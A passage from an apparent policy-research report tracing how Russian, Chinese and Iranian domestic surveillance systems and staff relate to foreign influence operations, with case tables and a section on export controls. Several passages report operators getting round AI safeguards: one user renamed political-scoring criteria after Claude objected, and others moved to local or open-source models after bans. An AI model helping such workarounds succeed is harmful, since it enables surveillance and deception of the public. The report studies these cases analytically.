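Lantern's *Kazakhstan* records that Geedge was setting up its finished system for Kazakhtelecom by 30 January 2019. That was more than three years before the first known reports from Xinjiang. One reason may be that Xinjiang already lay behind the Great Firewall. Kazakhstan had no such national system and needed one sooner. In Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, Geedge built provincial systems separate from the national one, according to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*.

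In Xinjiang, Geedge worked with MESA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on tools for tracking individuals. Software called Cyber Narrator draws a graph of a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and the websites they visit. Another tool alerts officials when a chosen person enters a certain area, changes SIM cards, makes an international call or uses a foreign social media app. A third maps the locations of a monitored group to detect unusual gatherings. These tools go beyond censorship and serve the same purpose as the police files on petitioners and protesters.

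Some of the groundwork for the Xinjiang tools appears first in the Kazakh code. On 2 July 2019 a developer added a field for a subscriber's identity to the Kazakh system's controls for tampering with web pages. The same system collected the login records that internet providers keep on their customers. Those records link anonymous traffic to a known person, which the Xinjiang tools require.

Kazakhstan may also have been ahead of Xinjiang in blocking. An internal report of 15 May 2023 on one of Xinjiang's mobile networks warned that the usual method, inspecting a copy of the traffic, was struggling with QUIC, a newer protocol that can carry web traffic. It recommended putting equipment directly in the traffic's path. Geedge had already made a version of its interception engine for Kazakhstan, with a release number that points to September 2021. That engine has to be in the path because it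 decrypts traffic as it passes.

Geedge did not necessarily copy the Xinjiang system from Kazakhstan. MESA could have built the same functions earlier for a Chinese client whose files are missing or unread, since analysts have studied only part of the source code. Work on the Kazakhstan and Xinjiang systems also overlapped for years. Customers in Kazakhstan and Ethiopia bought the system before the Xinjiang project began, so it was not first developed in Xinjiang and then exported to them. That sequence remains possible for Myanmar and Pakistan.

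Information from customers also travelled back to China. Geedge's staff there managed foreign systems remotely, and InterSecLab found that the company shared data about customers' internet users with students at MESA. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) describes a July 2024 meeting in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, where researchers discussed how to stop people getting around the firewall. By then Geedge had watched users in at least four other countries try to do the same.

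### SORM

For Russia the order is much clearer. The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed SORM (System for Operative Investigative Activities) in the late 1980s, and Access Now's *Commonwealth of Surveillance States* describes how governments throughout Central Asia later copied it. SORM consists of equipment at every telecoms company and internet provider, a control panel at the security service, and a channel connecting them. The first version covered telephone calls, and later ones added internet traffic and a searchable long-term store of who communicated with whom.

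In the American and European models of interception, the police ask the telecom operator for a person's communications, and the operator collects them and hands them over. Under SORM, Russia's system, an officer enters the target at a control panel and the equipment collects the communications directly. The operator pays for the equipment but cannot see whom the officer is watching. Russian law requires a warrant, but the officer does not have to show it to the operator. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights, ruling on a case brought by Roman Zakharov, found that Russian law did not adequately protect people against abuse. It was also concerned that SORM searches left no logs for an investigator to check.

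Selling SORM means exporting a legal arrangement as well as hardware, because operators have no reason to buy the equipment until their government requires them to install it. Belarus imposed that requirement by presidential edict in 2010, and Kyrgyzstan made it a condition of operators' licences. *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025), by the US threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, concludes that Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Cuba and Nicaragua almost certainly base their digital surveillance on SORM. It identifies at least eight Russian suppliers and fifteen likely telecoms customers.

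Low prices, a shared language and similar laws helped Russian companies sell their systems. In 2012 a committee of the Kyrgyz parliament found that Russian equipment would cost about a third as much as equipment from Verint, an American-Israeli competitor. Nicaragua's Yota cited cost, Russian-language support and a wish to back a Russian manufacturer as reasons for choosing a compatible Russian product.

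The evidence is stronger for some of the six countries than for others. Recorded Future used company websites, archived customer lists, press reports and laws. For Kazakhstan, these sources are consistent. The state's 2017 rules give the security service real-time access, and the Russian company Protei describes building an interception system for two Kazakh operators. The laws of Cuba and Nicaragua don't mention SORM. Protei lists Cuba's state operator as a customer, but it also sells video conferencing and banking products, so the listing does not necessarily mean that it sold SORM to the operator.

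Kyrgyzstan is one buyer of such systems, and at least eleven of its state agencies have access to SORM. In August 2021 the interior ministry acknowledged that it had wiretapped more than 100 opposition politicians, lawyers and activists early that year. The ministry said it was investigating the protests of October 2020, yet some of those wiretapped had not taken part.

Recorded Future also judges that Moscow can likely get into systems that Russian companies have installed abroad. The suppliers' ties to Russian security services and the value of the data make this plausible, but the study documents no case of it. With access, Russian officers could learn what Kyrgyz or Cuban politicians were saying in private. That would be espionage, and the Kremlin's known influence operations don't appear to have used it.

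Kazakhstan bought interception equipment from Russia and filtering equipment from China. *Russia and China in Central Asia's Technology Stack* (Welch 2025) finds that governments across the region also draw on both countries, relying mainly on Chinese technology and Russian models of regulation. By mixing suppliers, these governments are choosing what suits them.

### Police data and facial recognition

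Geedge's files cover one company, and SORM's suppliers reveal little about how they improve their products. The best statistical evidence that domestic control helps exports comes from three studies of facial recognition, written by overlapping groups of economists.

They argue that police forces have more images for training facial recognition software than any private company could collect. A company that wins a police contract may get access to these images. It can then use the improved software, or the lessons from building it, in products for shops, banks and foreign governments.

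Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested the first part of this on Chinese companies. They matched facial recognition companies to their government contracts and counted the new software products each company registered. They compared companies whose police clients had many surveillance cameras with companies whose clients had few, before and after the contract. This separated the effect of data from the effects of the money and better reputation that any government contract brings. Companies whose clients had many cameras later produced substantially more commercial software than the others.

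However, the number of cameras shows only how much video a police force could collect, not whether the company ever received it. The number of registered products also doesn't measure their quality.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same three economists and Andrew Kao connected this to repression. They combined 9,267 reported incidents of unrest in China with almost three million government contracts and found that local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced protest, they used the weather, which affects protests independently of police purchases. Weather that usually led to protests had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. Companies that won the contracts produced about 49 percent more software in the following two years than before, and became more likely to export.

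That last result is the closest the research comes to demonstrating the whole mechanism, because the contracts followed unrest and the exports followed the contracts. But a contract could also help a company find foreign buyers by advertising its product. Reported unrest is an imperfect measure in a country that censors news of protests.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, examines 1,636 AI export deals between 2008 and 2021. In facial recognition, Chinese companies made 201 deals and American companies 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology, so poorer countries' demand for cheap Chinese goods does not fully explain the pattern.

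These are correlations between countries, and the study counts deals without regard to size. A government facing protests might buy cameras from whichever seller asks the fewest questions about how they will be used. The study also doesn't trace any exported product back to images from Chinese police. On the available evidence, it is *likely* that police contracts helped Chinese facial recognition companies export, and less certain that police data was the reason.

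Nothing comparable exists for the software used in influence operations. The mechanism should be weaker there, because a camera does much the same job in Kenya as in China, but Chinese police data would not have solved GoLaxy's problems on foreign platforms.

### Lakana 360

Mali got a national surveillance system without buying one from such an industry. One consultant used Claude to build the Lakana 360 phone-interception platform to cover about 25 million SIM cards. According to Anthropic, it can monitor communications on all of the country's mobile networks and generate dossiers on chosen people. Claude designed the software but did not analyse the dossiers.

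A government would usually go to Protei or Geedge instead, which have spent years developing their products with Russian or Chinese state customers. The consultant had no such history. But connecting databases, sorting records and summarising them for an officer are ordinary software tasks, and a general-purpose model learned to do them from data that had nothing to do with policing. Police contracts give a company much less of an advantage in this kind of work than in facial recognition.

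The consultant could not supply the state's authority over the operators, but Mali's government already had it. The power to order phone companies to hand over their traffic is the hardest part of an interception system.

Because the platform ran on local models, Anthropic's ban did not shut it down. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says other users have also moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards got in their way. He thinks AI is making surveillance cheaper without much changing whom governments target. The public account doesn't establish how well Lakana 360 works or whom Mali has used it against. Even so, one consultant's work shows that a state can build such a system without importing one that another state developed for domestic control.

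### Whether anyone used these systems for influence

A gateway in the path of a country's internet traffic could alter pages as well as block them. The Kazakh version of Geedge's software included templates for redirecting a reader to another page, replacing part of a page and inserting new material. In principle, an official could change a news story before it reached the reader, without using a fake account.

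In practice, encryption makes pages hard to alter, because the system has to decrypt a page before changing it. That requires the user's browser to trust the government's certificate, and the large browser makers refused to accept Kazakhstan's. Lantern's index records that the software had these functions and that equipment for decrypting traffic was running in Astana and Almaty, but it contains no example of anyone changing a news story.

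Global Voices reports that Geedge worked with Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, to promote the image of a "state that listens", and that the authorities used Chinese tools to monitor and manipulate the resulting dialogue. InterSecLab, quoted in The Diplomat, is more cautious, saying that the products let the government keep "a veneer of political reform" while it controlled the population. Watching a public debate and blocking parts of it are forms of control, whereas an influence operation would steer the debate through hidden speakers, which InterSecLab doesn't describe. Even if the Global Voices account is right, the audience was Kazakh and the operation domestic.

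Geedge could pose a greater risk of foreign influence operations than its customers do, because its engineers in China had remote access to networks in other countries. They could have seen which foreign news sites people in Myanmar or Pakistan visited, and perhaps interfered with them. No published investigation reports that Geedge or a Chinese agency used this access to spread propaganda. The grade for reuse of an exported system in a foreign influence operation is *not shown* for both Geedge's gateway and SORM.

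Geedge is distantly connected to GoLaxy, a company that builds fake accounts. Fang Binxing's laboratory, the forerunner of MESA, began in 2008 at the Institute of Computing Technology, which also produced GoLaxy, and moved to another institute of the Academy in 2012. But no public document shows GoLaxy using traffic data from Geedge, or Geedge offering personas to its foreign customers.

Some sellers combine surveillance and influence work. The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria and drew up the plan for bots and mass complaints against Uyghur journalists also wrote bids and brochures for surveillance platforms. But the intended buyers were Chinese government bureaus, not foreign governments.

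The clearest example of a seller offering both monitoring and influence operations to foreign customers comes from outside Russia, China and Iran. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account working for, or on behalf of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The operator had Claude sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf into six groups, such as clerical, military and diaspora, and mark whether they supported their government. The results went into briefings that recommended counternarratives, written in formal Arabic and styled as official documents. Separately, the operator had a stock of more than 255 fake accounts and had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas on both sides of Iranian politics.

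The customers were probably governments in the Gulf. Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, had earlier found an S2T brochure advertising fake accounts for infiltrating private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, so the personas may have been meant for spying. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and did not think anyone had used the accounts.

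## What the cases share and where they differ

The table covers the cases from Russia, China and Iran, with Venezuela's fatherland card for comparison. The dates are the earliest in the public record, and some mark only when an investigator noticed the work. The grades are for reuse, regardless of whether the domestic or foreign audience came first.

| Case | At home since | Abroad since | What carried over | Grade | Reach abroad |
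|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | 2013, perhaps 2009 | 2013–14 | Managers and working methods | Shown | Almost 31 million Facebook shares, 2015–17 |
| ANO Dialog | 2019 | 2022 | Officials and methods | Likely | No separate figure |
| Social Design Agency and Structura | None known | 2022 | Nothing found | Not shown | At least 828,842 clicks, 2023–24 |
| GoLaxy | 2009 | 2020 | Monitoring routine; collection software | Shown for the routine, likely for the software | Four accounts identified |
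| Beijing TRS | Undated | None confirmed | Nothing found | Not shown | None known |
| Chinese police, watching exiles | Undated | By 2026 | Staff and methods | Shown | Does not apply |
| Chinese police, harassing exiles | Undated | By 2023 | Staff and methods | Likely | One of three accounts checked was restricted |
| Chinese police, persuading foreigners | Undated | 2016–17 | Staff | Likely | Under 0.3 percent of posts drew over 300 shares or comments |
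| Iranian propaganda offices | Undated | Undated | Rewriting of bulletins; staff | Shown for the rewriting, likely for staff | Category 3, arguably 2 |
| Emennet Pasargad | Undated | 2018 | Nothing found | Not shown | Emails to tens of thousands of voters |
| Cognitive Design Production Center | None known | 2023 | Nothing found | Not shown | None known |
| Arman units | Undated | By 2026 | Staff | Shown | Does not apply |
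| Kashef | Undated | 2022, alleged | Personal records | Likely | Does not apply |
| Geedge's gateway and SORM | 2014; late 1980s | Sales only | Nothing found in influence work | Not shown | None known |
| Max, China's online ID, fatherland card | 2025; 2025; 2016–17 | None known | Nothing found | Not shown | None known |

### What carried over

Almost all the high grades are for staff and methods. Software is graded *likely* only for the GoLaxy programs that collect posts and profile their authors, and data only for Kashef.

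The methods that carried over from domestic control to foreign operations were mostly for watching people and reporting on them. A briefing template works as well for a march in Vancouver as for a petitioner in a Chinese city, because the officer only has to read. Addressing foreigners requires languages, believable accounts and ways to evade moderators, which operators mostly had to acquire separately. The main exceptions are the Russian troll factory's commenting routine and the Iranian offices' rewriting of bulletins, which did carry over.

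The three countries differ in what they reused. In Russia, managers and officials took on foreign work and used commercial tools for it. China reused the most, because both its police units and its software industry work on domestic and foreign audiences. In Iran, the same offices address both audiences, and it is not known which they addressed first.

The timing of these cases is also of little use in predicting when a domestic organisation will turn outward. The troll factory set up a department for Americans about a year after its first documented political comments, whereas Dialog took three years to turn outward and GoLaxy roughly eleven.

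### Operations with no known domestic root

Several foreign operations have no domestic predecessor that investigators have found. The most successful is Storm-1516, the researchers' name for a Russian operation that has spread invented stories about Ukrainian and Western politicians since August 2023. In a May 2025 report, VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, attributed 77 campaigns to it. By April 2026 the operation had spread more than 190 stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

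A typical story starts with a video of a supposed whistleblower. The operators post it from a throwaway account, as they did in 45 of the 77 campaigns, or pay somebody with a following to post it. In at least half the campaigns, they then placed an article about the claim in another country's press, usually in Africa or the Middle East, so that the story seemed to have a local source. Influencers and CopyCop, a network of at least 293 fake news sites, repeat the claim and cite that article. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia, runs CopyCop. The prices are low, with one American account holder admitting to receiving $100 for a post and the news site *The South African* saying an intermediary had paid it about €620.

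According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise produced deepfakes and false stories about candidates in the 2024 American election at the direction of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The center is a Moscow think tank founded by the ultranationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin. The GRU helped pay for a server to run generative AI tools and for at least 100 websites. VIGINUM found close ties between Dougan and the think tank but could not confirm that it directs Storm-1516.

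Nothing in this record resembles a system for controlling Russians. In 2019 the think tank's director, Valery Korovin, reportedly wrote to the Defence Ministry offering to wage an internet war against the United States on its own territory, so his pitch was foreign from the start. The closest thing to a domestic past comes from gnidaproject's *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE*, which reports that a man sometimes presented as an expert from the centre had published smears of Alexei Navalny and other opposition figures. This evidence is too weak to grade above *not shown*.

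Microsoft described Storm-1516 as a likely offshoot of the troll factory, a judgment that DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) repeats, and Meduza reports that former troll factory employees are believed to work on it. The French investigators confirmed only some of the links. They found two campaigns that Storm-1516 must have coordinated with Project Lakhta, the troll factory's parent project, and at least 17 foreign news outlets that both had used. They also suspect that former Lakhta operators passed on practices such as hiring amateur actors and posting comments under Western news stories.

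All of these techniques are for foreign audiences. The connection to the troll factory is therefore *likely*, but the factory seems to have passed on its later experience with foreigners. If this counts as transfer from domestic control, it is indirect, through an organisation that had already moved from domestic to foreign audiences.

The radio operation in the Central African Republic has a similar connection to domestic politics in Russia. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce daily material praising the government and attacking France for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group created in 2017. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which it believes passed to Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023. Yevgeny Prigozhin controlled both Wagner and the troll factory. But nobody has identified a person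 or a tool that moved from Russian politics to the radio station, so this is only another case of common control.

This covert operation abroad took on some of the functions of domestic control, on behalf of another government. The user ran the station with Claude's help. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", scored employees' articles for their politics, and recommended whom to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political scoring, the user kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. The operation also tracked opposition politicians and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents.

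In an operation linked to the United Arab Emirates, a single user kept standing instructions that committed an AI persona called "Deadshot" to dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, the international Islamist movement. The user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to publish human rights reports, and profiled 18 members of the European Parliament. The user also wrote testimony, which was not to mention the Emirates, for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic attributes the operation to Emirati officials with high confidence but does not describe their domestic activities, so its account leaves open whether any part of the operation has a domestic precedent.

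LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and BBS Bilisim, a technology company in Istanbul, worked for clients. LKM registered its fake news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025, gave each one a matching X account, and had more than 250 other accounts to comment on the articles. It could rewrite one news story with opposite political slants for different countries, and the politics it promoted depended on the client. Investigators noticed the coordination when several sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

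The Turkish company BBS Bilisim sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. It combined census figures and millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 constituencies, and it managed about a thousand fake accounts. Customers could set how many artificial views each politician should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister. Like GoLaxy, which used Taiwan's household records, BBS Bilisim got the personal data it needed from the target country. Neither firm seems to have needed practice in controlling its own country's citizens.

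### The campaign against American data centres

The Chinese network behind the campaign against American data centres is harder to classify. OpenAI linked it to a probable contractor for provincial governments. That company seems to supply public opinion services, and the network targeted overseas Chinese as well as Americans. Its operators posed as immigrants, students and mothers to urge a former Chinese police officer in the United States to talk about America's failings, and they messaged a YouTuber for the same purpose.

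But OpenAI did not establish what the company had sold to the provinces, or whether the same team worked on Chinese platforms. The company's uploaded work report covered Facebook, including how to combine posts with paid advertising and keep backup accounts. The domestic root is therefore *not shown*, although a single contract or staff list could change that.

The second cluster in the same report, which attacked US tariffs, is a stronger candidate for transfer because its users also asked about routine police matters in China. They wanted a design for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send alerts. This cluster supports the table's grade for police staff, but it does not make the data-centre campaign a case of transfer, since the two had separate operators as far as anyone knows.

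### What the table leaves out

Most of the operations in the table were discovered abroad and only then traced back to their domestic past. The troll factory is an exception, since Russian reporters were inside it before its American work became known. Cases found this way can suggest how often a foreign operation has a domestic past. They can't show how often a domestic system is later used abroad, which is the figure that matters for prediction, because the table mostly omits systems that were only used at home.

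The table probably leaves out many domestic control bodies that have no role in foreign influence work. ChinaFile's study covers thousands of procurement notices, whereas the table includes only a handful of Chinese companies and units. Some of the other buyers presumably read foreign platforms for complaints about themselves, but a county propaganda department or a hospital has little reason to deceive American voters. The table does include Max, the online ID service and SORM, none of which has a known role in foreign influence work. They only partly correct the imbalance, because they were included for being large and well known.

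Which operations come to light also depends on who is looking for them. American companies and Western governments look hardest at operations aimed at their own users and voters. Anthropic investigated the radio operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the mercenary group, and nobody knows how many similar stations have no outside group watching them. AI companies have little view of how people use open-weight models. This gap probably hides Chinese police units more than French advertising agencies, since the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had tried such models.

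The label "no known domestic root" is weak for the opposite reason. Investigators who want a network taken down have to find its accounts, servers and paymasters, but they don't need to know what its operators did before. The table perhaps ought to include the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites, also called Portal Kombat. VIGINUM (2024) used the network's server addresses to find 147 older news portals aimed at Russian and Ukrainian readers, in an ecosystem dating from 2013. The network now has more than 200 sites aimed at countries around the world, and Hanhijärvi reports that chatbots and Wikipedia articles have cited it. This would be a move from Russian and neighbouring audiences to distant ones. But one technical trace from one source does not meet the standard for *likely*, and a website that publishes news for Russians is not necessarily an instrument for controlling them.

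Searching only for foreign operations overstates how often domestic systems are extended abroad, while shallow research into operators' careers understates how often foreign operations grew out of domestic ones. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

### Other explanations

Much of the resemblance between the foreign and domestic campaigns could come from the same people directing both, without any transfer from one to the other. Two European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official whose staff also run domestic politics, directs the information war against the West. According to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, leaked messages from the agency imply that Storm-1516 at least coordinates with another Presidential Administration official, Sofia Zakharova.

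A common master explains the Social Design Agency better than transfer does, and it fits the Iranian offices, which use a single doctrine for both audiences, at least as well. It explains Storm-1516 less fully, since the GRU reportedly funds that operation. Hanhijärvi describes Russia's services and contractors as rivals whose efforts often overlap or contradict each other, which one would not expect from a single tightly run office. A common master also fails to explain why the people doing the foreign work had already done the same job at home, for which there is direct evidence in the cases of the troll factory and the Chinese cyber police.

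The second possible explanation is money. Vendors sell whatever customers want, and a state that controls its population is one large customer. LKM and BBS Bilisim fit this explanation without further assumptions. So does a small case in Kenya, where Anthropic found one operator using an identical marketing routine to praise the energy minister and to promote retail brands.

In China the commercial explanation and the transfer claim partly overlap. GoLaxy also marketed its system to companies, but official demand created much of the industry, and the firm's later customers for foreign work were state bodies. Without the domestic market, Chinese vendors would therefore have been smaller and less experienced, even if profit was their only motive. The commercial explanation does not account for police officers or the seminary in Mashhad, who were not selling anything.

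General-purpose AI does not explain well how these cases began, because GoLaxy's monitoring, the troll factory, Spamouflage and the Chinese police's first American personas are all older than ChatGPT. It may still be a good explanation of what happens next. In several operations Claude wrote manuals, job descriptions, target lists and schemes for grading employees, work that Anthropic says would otherwise need a staffed office. This kind of organisational experience was the main thing Russian managers brought from domestic politics, and a newcomer can now get a passable version of it from a chatbot.

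AI does not replace all of a security state's capabilities. The Emirati operator needed more than a language model to put an exile's father under house arrest, and the radio station in Bangui already had a transmitter. But the argument that operators need domestic practice to run campaigns aimed at foreign publics was never strong, and it is getting weaker.

### Domestic AI and the open market

Russian and Chinese influence operators differ in how they use AI. In her comparison for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, Hanhijärvi found that Russian operators rely on AI tools from the open market because Russia cannot spend much on developing its own for this purpose. Chinese operators use foreign tools too, but they also have strong domestic ones. She thinks Russia does not need its own models, since its strategy is to cause confusion by trying many things at once.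 Chinese networks increasingly use AI to monitor and target individuals as well as to write content, which is closer to what police and propaganda offices do in China.

"Domestic" has a different meaning in her comparison than in the transfer claim. DeepSeek's models are made in China, but they are general-purpose products that anyone can download, so an operation that uses them has not reused a tool of Chinese domestic control. GoLaxy's collection software is a better example of such reuse, and GoLaxy's files are the main evidence in her paper for Chinese operators using domestic AI. The finding therefore supports transfer in China only about as far as the GoLaxy case does.

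Two cases from 2024 to 2026 complicate the contrast. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise built its own AI server, according to the US Treasury, to avoid foreign hosting services that would block its work. A Russian operator can thus be independent of American companies without having a Russian model. Both Chinese clusters in the June 2026 report used ChatGPT to write about American technology, and OpenAI could not say why they did not use a Chinese model. Easy access to strong domestic AI evidently does not determine which model an operator uses.

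### Whether practice at home helped

Since the troll factory's American campaign, influence operations with a domestic past have mostly reached no more people than those without one. This suggests that controlling people at home is not good training for persuading people abroad.

Storm-1516 has done better than any other recent operation in the table. A false story accusing the American vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz of sexual assault got more than five million views on X in under 24 hours. A single post about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, drew at least 2.3 million, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. JD Vance, then a senator, publicly repeated the false claim that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with stolen aid, which would meet the test for Category 5 of the Breakout Scale. But views do not measure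 belief, and VIGINUM says the operation's real effect on public debate is hard to estimate.

Anthropic rated the radio operation Category 4, though that rating depends partly on a station that Wagner itself founded. It rated the Emirati operation Category 3, and LKM and BBS Bilisim Category 2. In the other group, hardly anyone noticed the Chinese police campaigns, Doppelganger received about 104 clicks per campaign, and the Iranian offices were given a generous Category 3 rating. The data-centre campaign, which may have had a domestic past, did not spread beyond its own accounts.

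Distribution explains this ranking better than experience does. The radio operation had a station, Storm-1516 pays people who already have followers, and Russian state media can publish what their staff write. Spamouflage had thousands of accounts and worked office hours, but it had almost no audience. Some habits from domestic work may even have done harm, since a commenter in a controlled system can fill a quota without persuading anyone.

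The comparison is rough because it covers about a dozen operations with different budgets and targets, and several ratings come from the company that shut the operation down, sometimes before it could build an audience. Successful operations may also stay hidden for longer, so the ones investigators catch may be weaker than average. Chinese networks are not always ignored. Hanhijärvi notes a group of more than 30 pro-Chinese YouTube channels, linked to a company, that drew over 120 million views before researchers exposed it in 2023. The group's domestic history is unknown.

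The troll factory remains the best argument that practice at home helps operations abroad, because the company had targeted Russians before its posts aimed at Americans spread so widely. But its marketing techniques could also explain that spread, and one success is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Low engagement may matter less to the people who fund a campaign than to outside analysts. Leaked documents show that Russian operators treat Western media attention as a "metric of success", Hanhijärvi writes, and the Social Design Agency's reports count debunkings and how widely they spread. A campaign that few foreigners read can therefore look successful in a report to the Kremlin if enough journalists debunk it.

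## What export controls can reach

Export controls make a seller obtain a government licence before shipping certain products, or anything at all to certain buyers. They could affect two kinds of sales. Western companies sell hardware and software that end up in the systems Russia, China and Iran use to control their own people, and Western law governs those sellers directly. Chinese and Russian companies also sell finished systems to governments such as Kazakhstan's, but Western law has very little power over those sales.

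The main exception is an American rule on re-exports. A foreign-made product needs a US licence if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value, or more than a tenth if it is going to an embargoed country such as Iran. Geedge's internet gateway, whose value lies mostly in Chinese software, could easily stay under that limit. American officials would also have to find out about a contract between a Chinese company and Myanmar's junta before they could enforce the rule.

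### Western parts inside the systems

The most specific example comes from Geedge's leaked files. According to Hioe (2026), InterSecLab found that ADLINK, a Taiwanese manufacturer, supplied Geedge with 1,708 network appliances in 2019 and 2020 for use in Kazakhstan. A licensing officer might have asked why a company founded by the father of the Great Firewall wanted so many. But Chinese manufacturers make similar machines, so a refusal would probably only have delayed the project.

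The French defence group Thales supplied licensing software called Sentinel, which Geedge used to cut off customers whose subscriptions had expired. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), Thales confirmed that Geedge was a client and denied any part in the surveillance. Both statements can be true, because without Sentinel, Geedge would have had more trouble collecting its fees, but the gateway would still have blocked VPNs.

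Export controls don't cover investment. Global Voices reports that Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar with Geedge hardware in its data centres, had received funds from Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. Frontiir denied helping with censorship.

Pakistan's firewall combined Chinese and Western equipment. Amnesty International found hardware from Niagara Networks, an American company, in the system that Geedge built there. Amnesty also traced the country's separate phone-interception system to Utimaco, a German company, which supplied it through Datafusion, an Emirati firm.

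The most detailed account for China is an Associated Press investigation published in September 2025. It describes IBM working in 2009 with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on plans for a national police intelligence system. IBM's i2 program, which maps the links between people, later reached police in Xinjiang. Landasoft, a former IBM partner, later sold Chinese police its own similar software. Dell and its then subsidiary VMware were still selling storage and cloud software to police in Xinjiang and Tibet in 2022. The companies said they had followed the law, which is plausible because the law covered little of what they sold.

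A ban on i2 today would not stop anyone from using Landasoft's program. Buyers learn from the products and advice they get, and no government can take back that knowledge.

No covert campaign aimed at foreign publics is known to have used any of these Western products. Blocking their export would hinder foreign operations only where those operations draw on domestic surveillance, and the best evidence of that concerns police watching exiles.

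### The instruments in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the US export controls. It requires licences to export crime-control equipment that police use, such as fingerprint analysers. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress suspended these licences for China. But the controls mostly cover specialised police hardware, so companies could still sell Chinese police ordinary servers and databases.

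The Entity List restricts named buyers instead of products, and it can be effective against a company that depends on Western business. In February 2024 the United States listed Sandvine, the Canadian company that had built Pakistan's first firewall, for helping governments monitor and censor the web. Sandvine withdrew from several dozen countries, and the United States removed it from the list that October. But Geedge had already taken over from Sandvine in Pakistan in 2023.

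Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculate that BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. The list becomes less effective when it isn't updated, because buyers change their names. Tenco Technology, listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, later took new and seemingly unrelated names, and BIS had to amend its entry in 2022 and again in 2024.

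In September 2025 BIS tried to close that gap by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. The change would have restricted an estimated 20,000 more companies in China alone. China retaliated, and after the two countries' presidents reached a trade truce that October, the Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute that favours a hard line on Beijing, writes that the department has also loosened other controls and reportedly paused plans to list more Chinese firms.

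The American rules most relevant to these cases are still proposals. In July 2024, BIS (2024) proposed controls on exports to "foreign-security end users", meaning bodies such as police and intelligence services. Americans would also need permission to give these bodies "support", which could include an engineer's work as well as a shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that officials would by default refuse permission for any transaction posing an "unacceptable risk", and could add such bodies to the Entity List under a new footnote.

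BIS also proposed adding facial recognition made for mass surveillance and crowd scanning to the crime-control list. According to the National Law Review, exporters would then need a licence to ship it to most countries, but not for products that only unlock a phone or admit staff to a building. The Review expects disputes over products that fall between these types, such as systems that scan travellers' faces at airports.

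A notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, extended the comment period to 15 October 2024. As of February 2026, no final rule had followed.

The European Union already has a broader clause in force. Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821 applies to cyber-surveillance products that are on no control list if they are specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information or telecoms systems. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority warns that the product may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the exporter learns this from its own checks, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The clause could cover a phone-interception system like the one in Pakistan, but it would not cover Sentinel or a network appliance, because neither is specially designed to watch people.

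The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their export controls, has had an entry for internet surveillance systems since 2013. The entry covers a product only if it works on a carrier's network, analyses traffic at the level of individual applications, extracts and indexes content and metadata, searches for identifiers such as a person's email address, and maps people's relationships. Geedge's gateway and its companion tool Cyber Narrator together come close to this description. But China is not a member of the arrangement, and Russia, which is, can block any tightening of the entry because members decide by consensus.

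### Testing the controls on the cases

| Case | Foreign inputs on record | Controls already in force | Would tighter controls have slowed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy | Posts from Western platforms, foreign phone numbers, proxy addresses | US listing of its investor Sugon | A little, if they limited its computing power |
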